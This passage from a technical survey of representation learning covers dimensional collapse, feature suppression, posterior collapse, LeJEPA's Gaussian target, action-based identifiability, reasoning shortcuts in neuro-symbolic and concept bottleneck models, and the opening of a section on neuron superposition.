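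Engineers put a small network, called a projector, between the representation and the loss, and discard it after training. Jing and colleagues found that the projector prevented the representation from losing dimensions. Dimensional collapse still appears in newer tests of SimCLR. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that adding random noise to the representation, as a VAE does, nearly doubled the number of dominant dimensions on one set of small photographs.

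### Easy features crowd out others

A representation can use all its dimensions and still omit a factor. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, placed two handwritten digits on a canvas and trained networks on the pictures. They kept one digit 20 pixels wide and enlarged the other. Afterwards they trained a linear classifier to read digits of the smaller size from each network's representation, with these accuracies in per cent:

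| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

At the higher temperature, SimCLR was hardly better than an untrained network at classifying the small digit, though it still classified the large digit with about 99 per cent accuracy.

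In another test, Chen and colleagues added a random number to each image as extra colour channels, identical in both views. With only a few bits added, the network learned almost nothing about the picture. The number makes the contrastive task easy because few other images share it. In a batch of 1,024 images, about one other image on average has the same 10-bit number, and each further bit halves the false matches. Larger batches make the task harder, but the batch size has to double to offset each added bit. A VAE of similar size suffered much less, because it has to reconstruct the picture as well as the number.

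Real photographs contain similar cues. Two crops of one photograph usually share a range of colours, so a network can match them by colour without recognizing the object. SimCLR removes this shortcut by recolouring the crops at random. This kind of change also makes a network lose information about colour, so engineers have to know in advance which factors the network can do without.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that better optimization would not solve the problem. They assumed that the factors are independent, that the number of negatives is unlimited, and that each factor is a point drawn uniformly from a sphere of the same dimension as the one the representations lie on. An encoder that outputs only the first factor then reaches the lowest possible InfoNCE loss, because it gives both views the same vector and covers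 the whole sphere evenly, which is enough to minimize the loss. An encoder that outputs only the second factor reaches the same loss.

To see what happens in practice, they trained 33 encoders on the pictures of ten colours, shapes and textures that Hermann and Lampinen had used. Encoders with a lower loss captured colour better but shape and texture worse. Lowering the temperature improved shape and texture but made colour worse. Their remedy slightly lowers the similarity of each positive pair and raises that of the negatives. The features already in use are then no longer enough, which pushes the network to learn others. This reduced the suppression and improved results on photographs and medical images.

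The problem also occurs in models trained on both images and text. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) links it to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which sometimes gives very similar representations to images with different meanings. If the caption for a photo of a dog on a sofa mentions only the dog, training on that pair does little to make the model represent the sofa.

### Posterior collapse

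The VAE loss does not penalize a coordinate for ignoring the input. If training produces such a coordinate, the result is posterior collapse, in which the posterior p(z | x), the distribution of z after seeing x, equals the prior p(z), the distribution of z before seeing x.

Engineers have blamed posterior collapse on powerful decoders and on the approximations that VAEs use. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, show that it can occur without either. By Bayes' rule,

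p(z | x) = p(z) · p(x | z) / p(x).

The posterior equals the prior exactly when p(x | z) is the same for every z. Wang and colleagues call z non-identifiable in this case. This report has so far used the term more broadly, to include mixed representations, which are not identifiable up to reordering even though their coordinates affect the data.

Their main example has data in two separate clusters, and a model with a two-valued variable z and a flexible decoder. Suppose the clusters are cows and camels. In one solution, z = 0 produces cows and z = 1 produces camels. In the other, both values produce cows half the time and camels half the time, so z carries no information about the data. The two solutions give the data the same probability. Calculating the posterior exactly does not help, because in the second solution the exact posterior has itself collapsed.

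A VAE can also drop a factor because it has a small effect on the data. With a linear decoder and the VAE loss given earlier, using a coordinate lowers the loss only if it explains a direction whose variance exceeds β/2. At β = 1, the best solution ignores a direction with variance 0.4, even if that direction distinguishes a tumour from healthy tissue.

Wang and colleagues prevent exact collapse by using a decoder that is injective by construction, so different values of z always produce different distributions of data. In their tests, these models kept more information than other VAEs did. But an injective decoder may still respond to z very weakly, and it can still mix the factors, because it stays injective if a rotation is applied to z first.

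### LeJEPA and the Gaussian target

Recent JEPAs are designed to prevent collapse by prescribing the distribution of the whole representation. *LeJEPA* (2025) argues for an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same variance in every direction, because it minimizes the worst-case error when the task that will use the representation is unknown. In the loss, an alignment term pulls together the representations of different views, and a regularizer called SIGReg pushes the distribution towards the Gaussian. SIGReg projects a batch of vectors onto random directions and measures how far each set of projections is from a one-dimensional Gaussian. The method needs no stop-gradient or averaged encoder, and it worked with more than 60 network designs, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters.

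*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, November 2026) showed that SIGReg can miss a partial collapse. Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 vectors that used only 48 of their 64 dimensions, and adjusted the vectors to minimise SIGReg. Every batch passed SIGReg's statistical test for being Gaussian, as did 90 per cent of batches that used only 32 dimensions.

The reason is sampling noise. When only r of d dimensions are in use, the variance of the projections differs between directions, and the size of these differences is 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), or about 0.010 for 48 of 64. Even a perfect Gaussian shows differences of about 2/n in a batch of n vectors, which is 0.008 for n = 256, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. Projecting onto more directions doesn't help, but a batch of 1,024 lowers the noise to 0.002 and makes the missing dimensions detectable.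 Trained LeJEPA models also used far fewer effective dimensions than they had, so the weakness matters outside constructed cases.

Das and Chaudhari also argue that the isotropic Gaussian is the wrong target. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. But the alignment term sums ρ²D over the images, where ρ is the length of an image's vector and D measures how much the directions of its views disagree. Suppose a clear image has D = 1, an ambiguous one has D = 4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. Giving the clear image the longer vector makes the sum 4 + 4 = 8, while giving it the shorter one makes the sum 1 + 16 = 17. Minimizing the alignment term therefore gives ambiguous images shorter vectors, and since these images tend to lie between classes, length comes to depend on direction.

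Replacing SIGReg with separate penalties on embedding lengths and directions raised accuracy from 78.9 to 81.0 per cent on a dataset with 100 image classes. Accuracy was 80.0 per cent when lengths and directions also had to be independent. A refined version, PolarReg, beat LeJEPA and its variants by 1.8 percentage points on the full ImageNet. Using dimensions unevenly is therefore not always a defect.

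### When a JEPA recovers Gaussian factors

If the Gaussian target holds exactly, LeJEPA can do more than avoid collapse. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume that the factors s are independent standard Gaussians, and that the second view contains

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for every factor. They prove that every encoder with the lowest alignment loss then recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection, however nonlinear the function that turned them into pictures.

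The proof compares how strongly different features correlate between the two views. With ρ = 0.9, a factor s has a correlation of 0.9 with its value in the other view. The correlation falls to 0.9², or 0.81, for the squared feature (s² − 1)/√2 and to 0.9³, or 0.73, for the corresponding cubic feature. Every nonlinear part therefore lowers the correlation and raises the loss. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that if the factors are independent, keep the same distribution in both views, and change by added noise, then only Gaussian factors guarantee linear recovery. Linear ICA, by contrast, cannot separate Gaussian factors.

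In simulations with up to 2,048 factors, linear functions of the representation explained more than 99.9 per cent of the factors' variance. With 4,096 factors, this required a larger batch. For pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints, the figure was up to 95 per cent when the researchers drew the joint angles from Gaussians. When the angles came from the arm's actual movements, linear functions of the angles explained at most half of the representation's variance, probably because the movements broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once.

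*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) changes some of these assumptions and proves a similar result for factors that lie on a sphere, such as viewing directions, if the target distribution is uniform on the same sphere. In the paper's experiments, a target with the wrong shape distorted the factors, so engineers need to know the right shape beforehand.

The requirement that every factor have the same ρ also matters. Suppose one factor has a correlation of 0.9 between views and another has 0.7. The square of the first factor has a correlation of 0.81, so it is more stable than the second factor. It is also uncorrelated with the first factor and can be scaled to variance 1, so VICReg's variance and covariance terms allow it. The encoder therefore lowers its loss by storing the first factor and its square and dropping the second factor. An exact Gaussian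 target excludes this solution because a factor and its square are not jointly Gaussian.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the rotation remains, so each coordinate may mix all the factors. This is harmless for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner whose objective, such as the distance to a goal, does not change under rotation finds the same plan in the rotated coordinates. But an engineer still cannot tell which coordinate represents the position of an arm.

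### Actions can rule out mixing

Liu and colleagues ask in *I Act Therefore I Am* (September 2026) what else a JEPA needs in order to separate the factors. Their model describes a changing scene with d factors. At each moment, every factor depends on some of the factors a moment earlier, on an action such as a robot's motor command, and on its own independent noise. A smooth invertible function turns the factors into the observation. The encoder produces the representation z_t, and the objective to minimize is

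−E[log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})] − λH(z_t).

The first part is low when the model predicts the next representation well from the current one and the action a. The second part rewards a high entropy H, so the representations spread out instead of collapsing. At the best solution, the representation keeps everything about the factors that the previous state and action can predict. But a representation that mixes the factors can also keep all of this information, so preventing collapse is not enough to separate them.

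Variety in the effects of the actions rules out mixing. For each factor, take the logarithm of its probability density given the past and the action, and record the slope and curvature at the factor's current value. With d factors, this gives a list of 2d numbers for each action. The condition requires 2d + 1 actions, and subtracting the list for one baseline action from each of the others must give 2d linearly independent lists. Two factors therefore require five actions, and ten require 21.

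The reason for this number is a count of equations:

1. Compare the log-density of the next state under an action with that under the baseline action. The change from true factors to learned coordinates adds the same correction to both, so it cancels.
2. If the model predicts each learned coordinate separately, the difference is a sum of functions of single coordinates. Its mixed derivative with respect to two different coordinates zⱼ and zₖ is zero.
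3. Written in terms of the true factors, that derivative contains two unknowns per factor: the product ∂sᵢ/∂zⱼ · ∂sᵢ/∂zₖ, and the second derivative ∂²sᵢ/∂zⱼ∂zₖ. The changes in curvature and slope multiply them.
4. The 2d actions give 2d independent equations for 2d unknowns, so all the unknowns are zero. No factor can then depend on two learned coordinates.

According to the theorem, if this condition holds and λ is greater than 1, every smooth encoder at the global minimum recovers each factor in its own coordinate, up to reordering and an invertible change of scale. This result requires the separate prediction in step 2, because if the model could represent any joint distribution of the coordinates, mixing them with the function from Locatello and colleagues' proof would leave the objective unchanged.

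The condition is hard to meet. In A-JEPA, the Gaussian version that Liu and colleagues use in practice, an action can change a factor's mean and its variance. If actions change only the means, the curvatures never change. If they change only the variances, slope and curvature always change in proportion. In both cases the lists are not independent, so the condition fails. The first case may easily occur in robotics, when a robot's commands move an object without affecting how unpredictable its position is.

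In simulations, Liu and colleagues matched each learned coordinate with one factor and averaged the absolute rank correlations, so a perfect score is 1. Increasing the number of actions from five to fifty raised the score from 0.86 to 0.96. The score also depended heavily on the balance between prediction and spread. Removing parts of the observation, so that it no longer determined the factors, lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.53.

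A-JEPA also separated the factors better than two other JEPAs in all four simulated control tasks shown as images. In one task, a nonlinear decoder could recover 98.9 per cent of the variance of the true state from the features of PLDM, one of the other two, but PLDM's separation score was only 0.485. This means PLDM kept nearly all the information about the state but mixed the factors together.

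After training on three kinds of robot arm, A-JEPA also predicted the movements of two other kinds 20 steps ahead, explaining more than 90 per cent of the variance, while the rival models did much worse. Each model predicted its own representations, so the scores are not a direct comparison of how well the models predicted the robots' physical states. Liu and colleagues do not claim that separating the factors caused the better predictions.

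### When the wrong part is easier to predict

A predictive model may also fail to separate the factors of interest because it uses its capacity to represent the background. In *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, Liu (2026) divides the data into a system, which the engineer cares about, and an environment, which is everything else. Liu claims that if the environment is easier to predict than the system, the best predictor represents the environment, and that larger models do not solve the problem.

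The central example has one variable of each kind:

s_{t+1} = 0.05s_t − 0.90e_t + noise

e_{t+1} = 0.98e_t + noise

The encoder compresses the system s and the environment e into one number, y = w₁s + w₂e, with w₁² + w₂² = 1. The loss is the squared error in predicting the next y from the current one. This error is 0.174 when y encodes only the system, 0.100 when it encodes only the environment, and 0.074 for the best combination of the two.

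These numbers do not support the claim. The best combination, y, has weights of about 0.72 on the system (s) and 0.69 on the environment (e), so it slightly favours the system. It is also almost impossible to predict. Because s and e nearly cancel, y has a variance of only 0.074, and the prediction explains 0.2 per cent of that. For the environment alone, the prediction explains 96 per cent. The loss is low because y hardly varies, which is a mild form of collapse. VICReg and LeJEPA push every coordinate towards a variance of 1 to prevent this. With that requirement, the best weights are about −0.48 on the system and 0.88 on the environment, so a corrected version of the example leans towards the environment. This loses little information about the system, though, because the environment alone determines 94 per cent of the system's variance.

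The experiments have similar weaknesses. Across 2,695 small neural networks, the system accounted for 49 per cent of the encoder's sensitivity on average, close to an even split. The paper describes no limit on the scale of these encoders' outputs, so shrinking the outputs alone could lower the error.

In another test, the environment was changed, and the error of networks that predicted both system and environment rose by a factor of 1.82, while the error of networks that predicted only the system did not rise. But the change doubled the environment's noise, which alone would raise the first group's unavoidable error by a factor of about 1.9, whatever the networks had learned. The paper also classifies 55 per cent of the first group as dominated by the environment, but this falls to one network in 51 if the environment must dominate by a margin of 5 per cent.

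One of Liu's calculations does not depend on the scale of y. If the task is to predict only the system's next value, the best single number to predict from is almost purely the environment. Its error is 0.050, compared with 0.174 for the system's own current value. This also matches the causal structure, because in these equations the environment largely determines what the system does next.

The general concern still holds when a representation has too few dimensions, and Klindt and colleagues' analysis of stability shows how serious it can be. Suppose the environment is a Gaussian factor with a correlation of 0.98 between views, and the system has a correlation of 0.5. The environment's square has a correlation of 0.98², its cubic counterpart has 0.98³, and so on. The first 34 of these features are more stable than the system. An encoder that only has to keep its coordinates uncorrelated,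 with variance 1, could therefore fill 34 dimensions with functions of the environment before it represented the system.

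## Do models built around named concepts learn those concepts?

Unlike the models in the previous section, some models are designed with named features. They first predict concepts people understand, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and then work out their answer from those predictions alone. If the training data label only the answers, nothing forces the output named "red light" to respond to red lights, even though the names make every decision seem easy to explain.

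### Right answers from wrong concepts

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network called the concept extractor gives each concept a probability, and a reasoning layer then applies logical rules that people wrote in advance. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Each training picture usually has only the label "stop" or "go", because labelling every concept is expensive.

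DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this kind, computes the probability of a label y for a picture x by adding up the probabilities of all concept combinations c that lead to y under the rule:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), over every c for which the rule gives y.

Suppose a picture shows a pedestrian and no red light. A correct extractor might give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.99 and "red light" 0.01. The car goes only if neither is present, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99, so it stops with a probability of about 0.99. An extractor that labels pedestrians as red lights would swap the two probabilities, but the product would be the same, and therefore so would the loss.

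Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the model reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training labels with concepts that do not match the true ones. An ordinary shortcut relies on a cue the designers did not intend, such as grass, whereas this car may respond to exactly the right things and only give them the wrong names.

Wrong concept names cause problems when people rely on them. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation includes a red light. If engineers reuse the same extractor in an ambulance and add a rule that lets the ambulance pass red lights in an emergency, it may treat a pedestrian in the road as a red light and drive on.

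### Counting the optimal maps

Let g be the true combination of factors in a picture, and let α be the map from true combinations to the combinations that the extractor reports. The rule β turns a combination into a label. Marconato and colleagues prove that the number of optimal maps is

Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support}.

Here A contains every map that the extractor's architecture allows, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The theorem gives the number of maps that lead to the correct label for every combination in the training data. It assumes that each picture determines its factors and that the factors determine the label.

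For the driving rule, an unrestricted extractor has these choices:

| True combination | Label | Combinations it may report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | 3 |
| Red light only | Stop | 3 |
| Both | Stop | 3 |

This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 optimal maps, one intended and 26 shortcuts. One shortcut maps every picture labelled "stop" to "red light only", so its output never includes a pedestrian.

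The extractor can also mix optimal maps, for example by giving the answers of two maps a probability of one half each. Two or more optimal maps therefore allow infinitely many optimal mixtures, although a system that predicts its concepts independently cannot express all of them. In DeepProbLog and similar probabilistic systems, every optimum is a mixture of the maps in the count, so if only the intended map remains, no shortcut of any kind is left.

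The count of 27 already assumes that all four combinations occur in the data, so more pictures would only repeat the same four conditions and would not lower the count. If pedestrians and red lights never appeared together, the extractor could map "both" to any of the four combinations, including "neither", and the count would rise to 36.

### Keeping the concepts apart

A different architecture can do what more data cannot. Suppose that the output "pedestrian" can depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and "red light" only on whether there is a red light. Then:

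1. A picture with neither must lead to "go", so both outputs are 0 when their factor is absent.
2. In a picture with only a pedestrian, "red light" is therefore 0. The label is "stop", so "pedestrian" must be 1.
3. By the same argument, "red light" must be 1 when there is a red light.

Only the intended map remains, which means disentanglement is built into the network. Engineers can sometimes achieve this by processing each object in the input separately.

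Marconato and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with complete data. In the first, the model received three bits and had to predict their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. In the second, it had to predict the sum of two handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. They compared DeepProbLog with two other systems. Semantic Loss adds a penalty when the predicted concepts and labels break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. They trained each system until they had 30 runs with nearly perfect likelihood, and then counted the runs that had learned a shortcut:

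| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks | Any of the three, concepts kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Sum of two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% | 0% |

The parity result is expected because four of the eight bit combinations share each label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps are optimal. If each output depends only on its own bit, through its own function, four maps remain. Three of them are shortcuts, because flipping any two bits leaves the parity unchanged. If the same function is applied to each of the three bits separately, only the intended map remains. With two bits, even a shared function could swap 0 and 1 without changing the parity.

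When the task is to add two digits, an extractor that takes both as input can output them in the wrong order and still get the right sum. A single function applied to each digit separately can't swap them, and pairs of equal digits determine its outputs. Two 4s must add up to 8, for example, so the function must output 4 when given a 4.

### Missing combinations defeat the architecture

The argument for separate outputs used pictures that show a pedestrian but no red light. Suppose pedestrians appear only at red lights in the training data. The red light alone is then enough to predict every "stop", so the "pedestrian" output can stay at 0 for every picture. This map and the correct one are both optimal, even though the architecture keeps the concepts apart. A car that learned the wrong map would not stop for a pedestrian at a green light.

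MNIST-EvenOdd, a variant of the addition task, has this kind of selection bias. Its training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model can exchange even digits for odd ones and still get every training sum right. For example, it can read a 4 as 9 and an 8 as 3, since 4 + 8 and 9 + 3 are both 12, if those readings also fit the sums of the other training pairs.

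All the models in this test kept their concepts distinct. Marconato and colleagues measured labels and concepts with the F1 score, which is 100 per cent for perfect predictions and falls with missed and false detections. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 per cent on labels and 0.1 per cent on concepts, Semantic Loss scored 99.3 and 0.2, and Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 and 0.3. The concept scores are far below what guessing would achieve, which shows that the models had learned a systematic but wrong assignment of concepts rather than failed to learn.

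### Shortcuts on real roads

The evidence from real driving scenes is less clear-cut. BDD-OIA is a collection of pictures from moving cars. Marconato and colleagues used it to train DeepProbLog to choose among four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) through 21 concepts and a set of safety rules. The scores were:

| Training | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
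| With an entropy term | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| With concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| With both | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Extractor trained on concept labels alone | 64.8% | 60.3% |

Even the extractor in the last row, which was trained directly on the concepts, scored only about 60 per cent, so much of the gap between the first row's 39.4 per cent and 100 per cent reflects hard pictures or poor concept labels. For many scenes, the labels marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent when they were present. These models were also far from optimal, with label scores near 70 per cent, so the theorem describes them only loosely.

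A gap of about 21 points remains, and its form fits the theory. For some actions, the model trained only on action labels output the same combination of concepts whatever was in the scene. The model with concept labels made fewer such errors, but its actions were slightly worse, so comparing the two on driving decisions alone would favor the model with the worse concepts.

### What each remedy rules out

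In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) derive simple formulas for the count when the data are complete. If n combinations share a label, they contribute a factor of nⁿ. Concept labels for v of them reduce the factor to nⁿ⁻ᵛ. A model that must also reconstruct its input perfectly has to report different combinations for different scenes, which changes the factors to n! and (n − v)!. For the driving rule, where n is 3 for "stop" and 1 for "go", this gives:

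| Remedy | Optimal maps |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Concept labels for one "stop" combination | 9 |
| Concept labels for two "stop" combinations | 3 |
| Concept labels for all three | 1 |
| Perfect reconstruction | 6 |
| Perfect reconstruction and labels for two | 1 |
| The ambulance's emergency rule as a second task | 4 |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but an unrestricted extractor may need them for nearly every combination of concepts. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations, although rules that link the concepts exclude some of them. An architecture that keeps the concepts separate needs fewer labels, because what the model learns about a pedestrian in one scene carries over to other scenes.

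Training on **several tasks** together constrains a model as one stricter rule would. Under the emergency rule, the ambulance stops only for pedestrians, which separates "red light only" from the other two "stop" combinations. The model can still swap or merge those two, which leaves 2² = 4 maps.

Some tasks rule out more incorrect readings than others. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) discusses an addition task with two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If one function reads every digit, 60 readings of these four digits give both sums. Also asking whether the first digit is larger than the second leaves 15. Asking for the product instead of the comparison leaves four, because exchanging 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. The overview incorrectly states that only the correct reading remains with the sum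 and product. Sum, product and comparison together leave only the correct reading, as does adding two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, to the original addition task.

In the 2023 experiments, the three systems' concept scores were all close to zero when the systems learned to add a few selected pairs of digits, and between 38 and 78 per cent when they learned to multiply them. When the systems learned both tasks, the scores were 98 per cent or higher. But engineers can't always find a second task that uses the same concepts.

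**Reconstruction** prevents the extractor from merging combinations but not from swapping their names. A decoder can draw a 4 from the concept "9" if the extractor uses "9" only for 4s. Reconstruction is also difficult for street scenes, where the decoder would have to rebuild an image of a pedestrian from a concept that contains no information about the background.

**Contrastive terms**, applied to the reported concepts, also discourage merging. They are easier to train than a decoder, but nobody has proved that they reduce the count. The changes used to produce the two views of a picture must also preserve its concepts, but rotating a handwritten digit, for example, can make it look like another digit.

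**An entropy term** rewards the extractor for using all the values of its concepts equally often. This discourages a constant output, but it has no formal guarantee either, and it favors the wrong outputs when the true concepts are rare, such as a red light, which is absent from most street scenes.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, where the shortcut exchanges digits rather than merging them, no single remedy was enough. The concept scores in per cent were:

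| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Combinations worked for two of the three systems. The third, Semantic Loss, did worse, probably because it predicts the label with an extra neural layer, which makes it easier to get the label right from wrong concepts.

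**Ensembles** expose shortcuts without removing them. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a method called bears, which trains several extractors and rewards them for finding different solutions. When shown a pedestrian, one extractor may detect a pedestrian and another a red light. Both concepts lead to "stop", so averaging the extractors' predictions leaves the label certain but gives each concept a probability of one half. If all the extractors agree about green lights, the averaged prediction for that concept stays certain.

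A single extractor that predicts its concepts independently cannot express doubt about which of two concepts is present while ruling out that both are absent. If it gave "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of one half each, "neither" would have a probability of one quarter, and the car would sometimes drive on. Five to ten extractors were enough in practice, and engineers can use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to label next. Agreement between the extractors is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

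### When the model learns the rules too

Often nobody can write the rules down in advance. A concept bottleneck model learns them, usually as a simple layer that computes the label from the concepts. The original version also learns from concept labels, but many later versions do not. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning the rules allows many more shortcuts, because an error in the concepts and an error in the rules can cancel out.

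Without concept labels, the learned concepts have no names, and people have to match them to the true factors afterwards. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any solution in which each concept corresponds to one factor. The concepts can be in a different order and their values can have different names, as long as the learned rule reverses those changes before it computes the label. Any other optimal pair of concepts and rule is a joint reasoning shortcut.

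In the driving example, suppose the model may learn any rule that assigns "stop" or "go" to the four reported combinations. Four rules assign "go" to one combination, and each allows 1 × 3³ = 27 optimal maps. Six rules assign "go" to two combinations, and each allows 2 × 2³ = 16 maps. Four rules assign "go" to three combinations, and each allows 3 × 1³ = 3 maps. The total is 108 + 96 + 12 = 216 optimal pairs of rule and map. Only eight are acceptable, since the model may swap the two concepts and reverse the meaning of either. The other 208 are joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when the rule was fixed. The gap grows quickly with the number of values. In a small digit task, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones.

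In that task, the model sees two digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. If the training data contain every pair except those with an even digit first and an odd one second, a model can map even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, then subtract the second value from the first. The result is correct for every training pair, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it is −1, which is not a valid label.

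Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on these biased data and tested it on the missing pairs. Without supervision of the concepts or the rule, its label score was 1 per cent. With labels for every concept, the score rose to 40 per cent. The model then got the concepts right, but the data still did not determine how the rule should treat the missing pairs. The label score reached 97 per cent only when the researchers also trained the rule on the true concepts, although the learned rule itself scored just 69 per cent.

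Unbiased data did not solve the problem either. Five models that learned their own rules for whether a sum of two digits is odd or even had label scores of 90 to 99 per cent but concept scores of 7 to 49 per cent. The same five models had concept scores of 80 to 99 per cent when they predicted the sum itself, a task that has no joint shortcuts if one function reads both digits. The models could evidently recognize the digits, so the low concept scores were due to the odd-or-even task. Reconstruction and entropy terms did not improve results on that task, and contrastive terms reduced merging but did not make the concepts correct.

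Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no joint shortcuts of the kind they count, every model with the highest likelihood learns acceptable concepts and rules. The proof assumes that the learned layer is never more confident when probability is split between two concept combinations with different labels than when it is all on one of them.

Concept bottleneck models can also fail through concept leakage, which these counts don't measure. In concept leakage, the value of a concept carries information that its name does not cover. Suppose a model gives "red light" a probability of 0.99 when the light is red and the road is wet, and 0.90 when the light is red and the road is dry. Both values correctly indicate a red light, so the concept score is perfect. But the next layer can recover the state of the road from the difference and use it to choose an action. An explanation that mentions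 only the red light is then incomplete, and a person who corrects the value to exactly 1 may change the action for reasons unrelated to the light. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 prevents this particular leak, but it also removes the model's ability to express uncertainty.

### Checking the rules before training

Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rules, the data and the architecture, so engineers can look for them before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat this search as a constraint satisfaction problem, like a sudoku that should have exactly one solution. The unknowns are the values the model assigns to its outputs, and the rules and training labels restrict those values.

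Suppose four outputs A, B, C and D should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the data require A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. Eight assignments that use each value once satisfy both equations. One is the intended assignment, and the other seven are shortcuts. Some shortcuts differ from the intended assignment only by swapping two values, such as 1 and 2.

Testing for such swaps is a natural first check, and Takemura and colleagues prove that any set of constraints without shortcuts must pass it. However, constraints that allow shortcuts can also pass. For example, suppose three outputs A, B and C take the values 0, 1 and 2, where B must be one more than A and C one more than B, counting 0 as one more than 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy these constraints. Swapping two values in any of them breaks a constraint, but moving every value up by one does not.

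Takemura and colleagues therefore use a logic solver to search for every alternative solution. If the solver finds one, their repair method fixes the value of an output on which that solution is wrong, then repeats the search. The repair takes at most as many steps as there are shortcuts. It can still be slow, because deciding whether any shortcut exists is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Counting the shortcuts and finding the smallest repair are also hard.

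A few well-chosen concept labels may be enough to pick out the right solution. With r possible values and k shortcuts, this takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. In the example with eight solutions, the minimum is two, and two labels are enough. Learning that A is 0 leaves two solutions, and learning that B is 1 leaves only the right one. In the worst case, people have to label every output on which the solutions differ.

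Most of this analysis considers only assignments that use each value exactly once, which excludes merged concepts and can hide shortcuts. In one of the paper's examples, five outputs, A to E, stand for the digits 0 to 4, and the constraints are A + A = 0, A + B = 1, C + D = 5 and C + E = 6. The intended assignment is the only one without repeated values. If values may repeat, C, D and E can also be 3, 2 and 3, or 4, 1 and 2. The solver can also search for such solutions, and engineers should let it do so unless another part of training, such as reconstruction, prevents the model from merging digits.

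## Are the features inside large trained networks mixed?

A large language model has no outputs named after concepts, so researchers look for the features it represents among its neurons, the units that each compute a single number called an activation. If each neuron responded to only one factor, researchers could read the representation one neuron at a time. For several years, much of the field believed that large networks were nothing like this. In late 2026, some researchers began to argue that most neurons are readable after all, while others maintain that networks trained in the usual way are disordered at a deeper level.

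### Neurons that share features

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such neurons that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

The standard explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network that needs more features than it has neurons can still give each feature its own direction if the directions don't have to be perpendicular. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts.

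Suppose the five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. If only the feature at 0 degrees is on, with strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. Ignoring every reading below 0.5 leaves only the active feature. But the first neuron has a non-zero activation for all five features and the second for four of them, so both look polysemantic.

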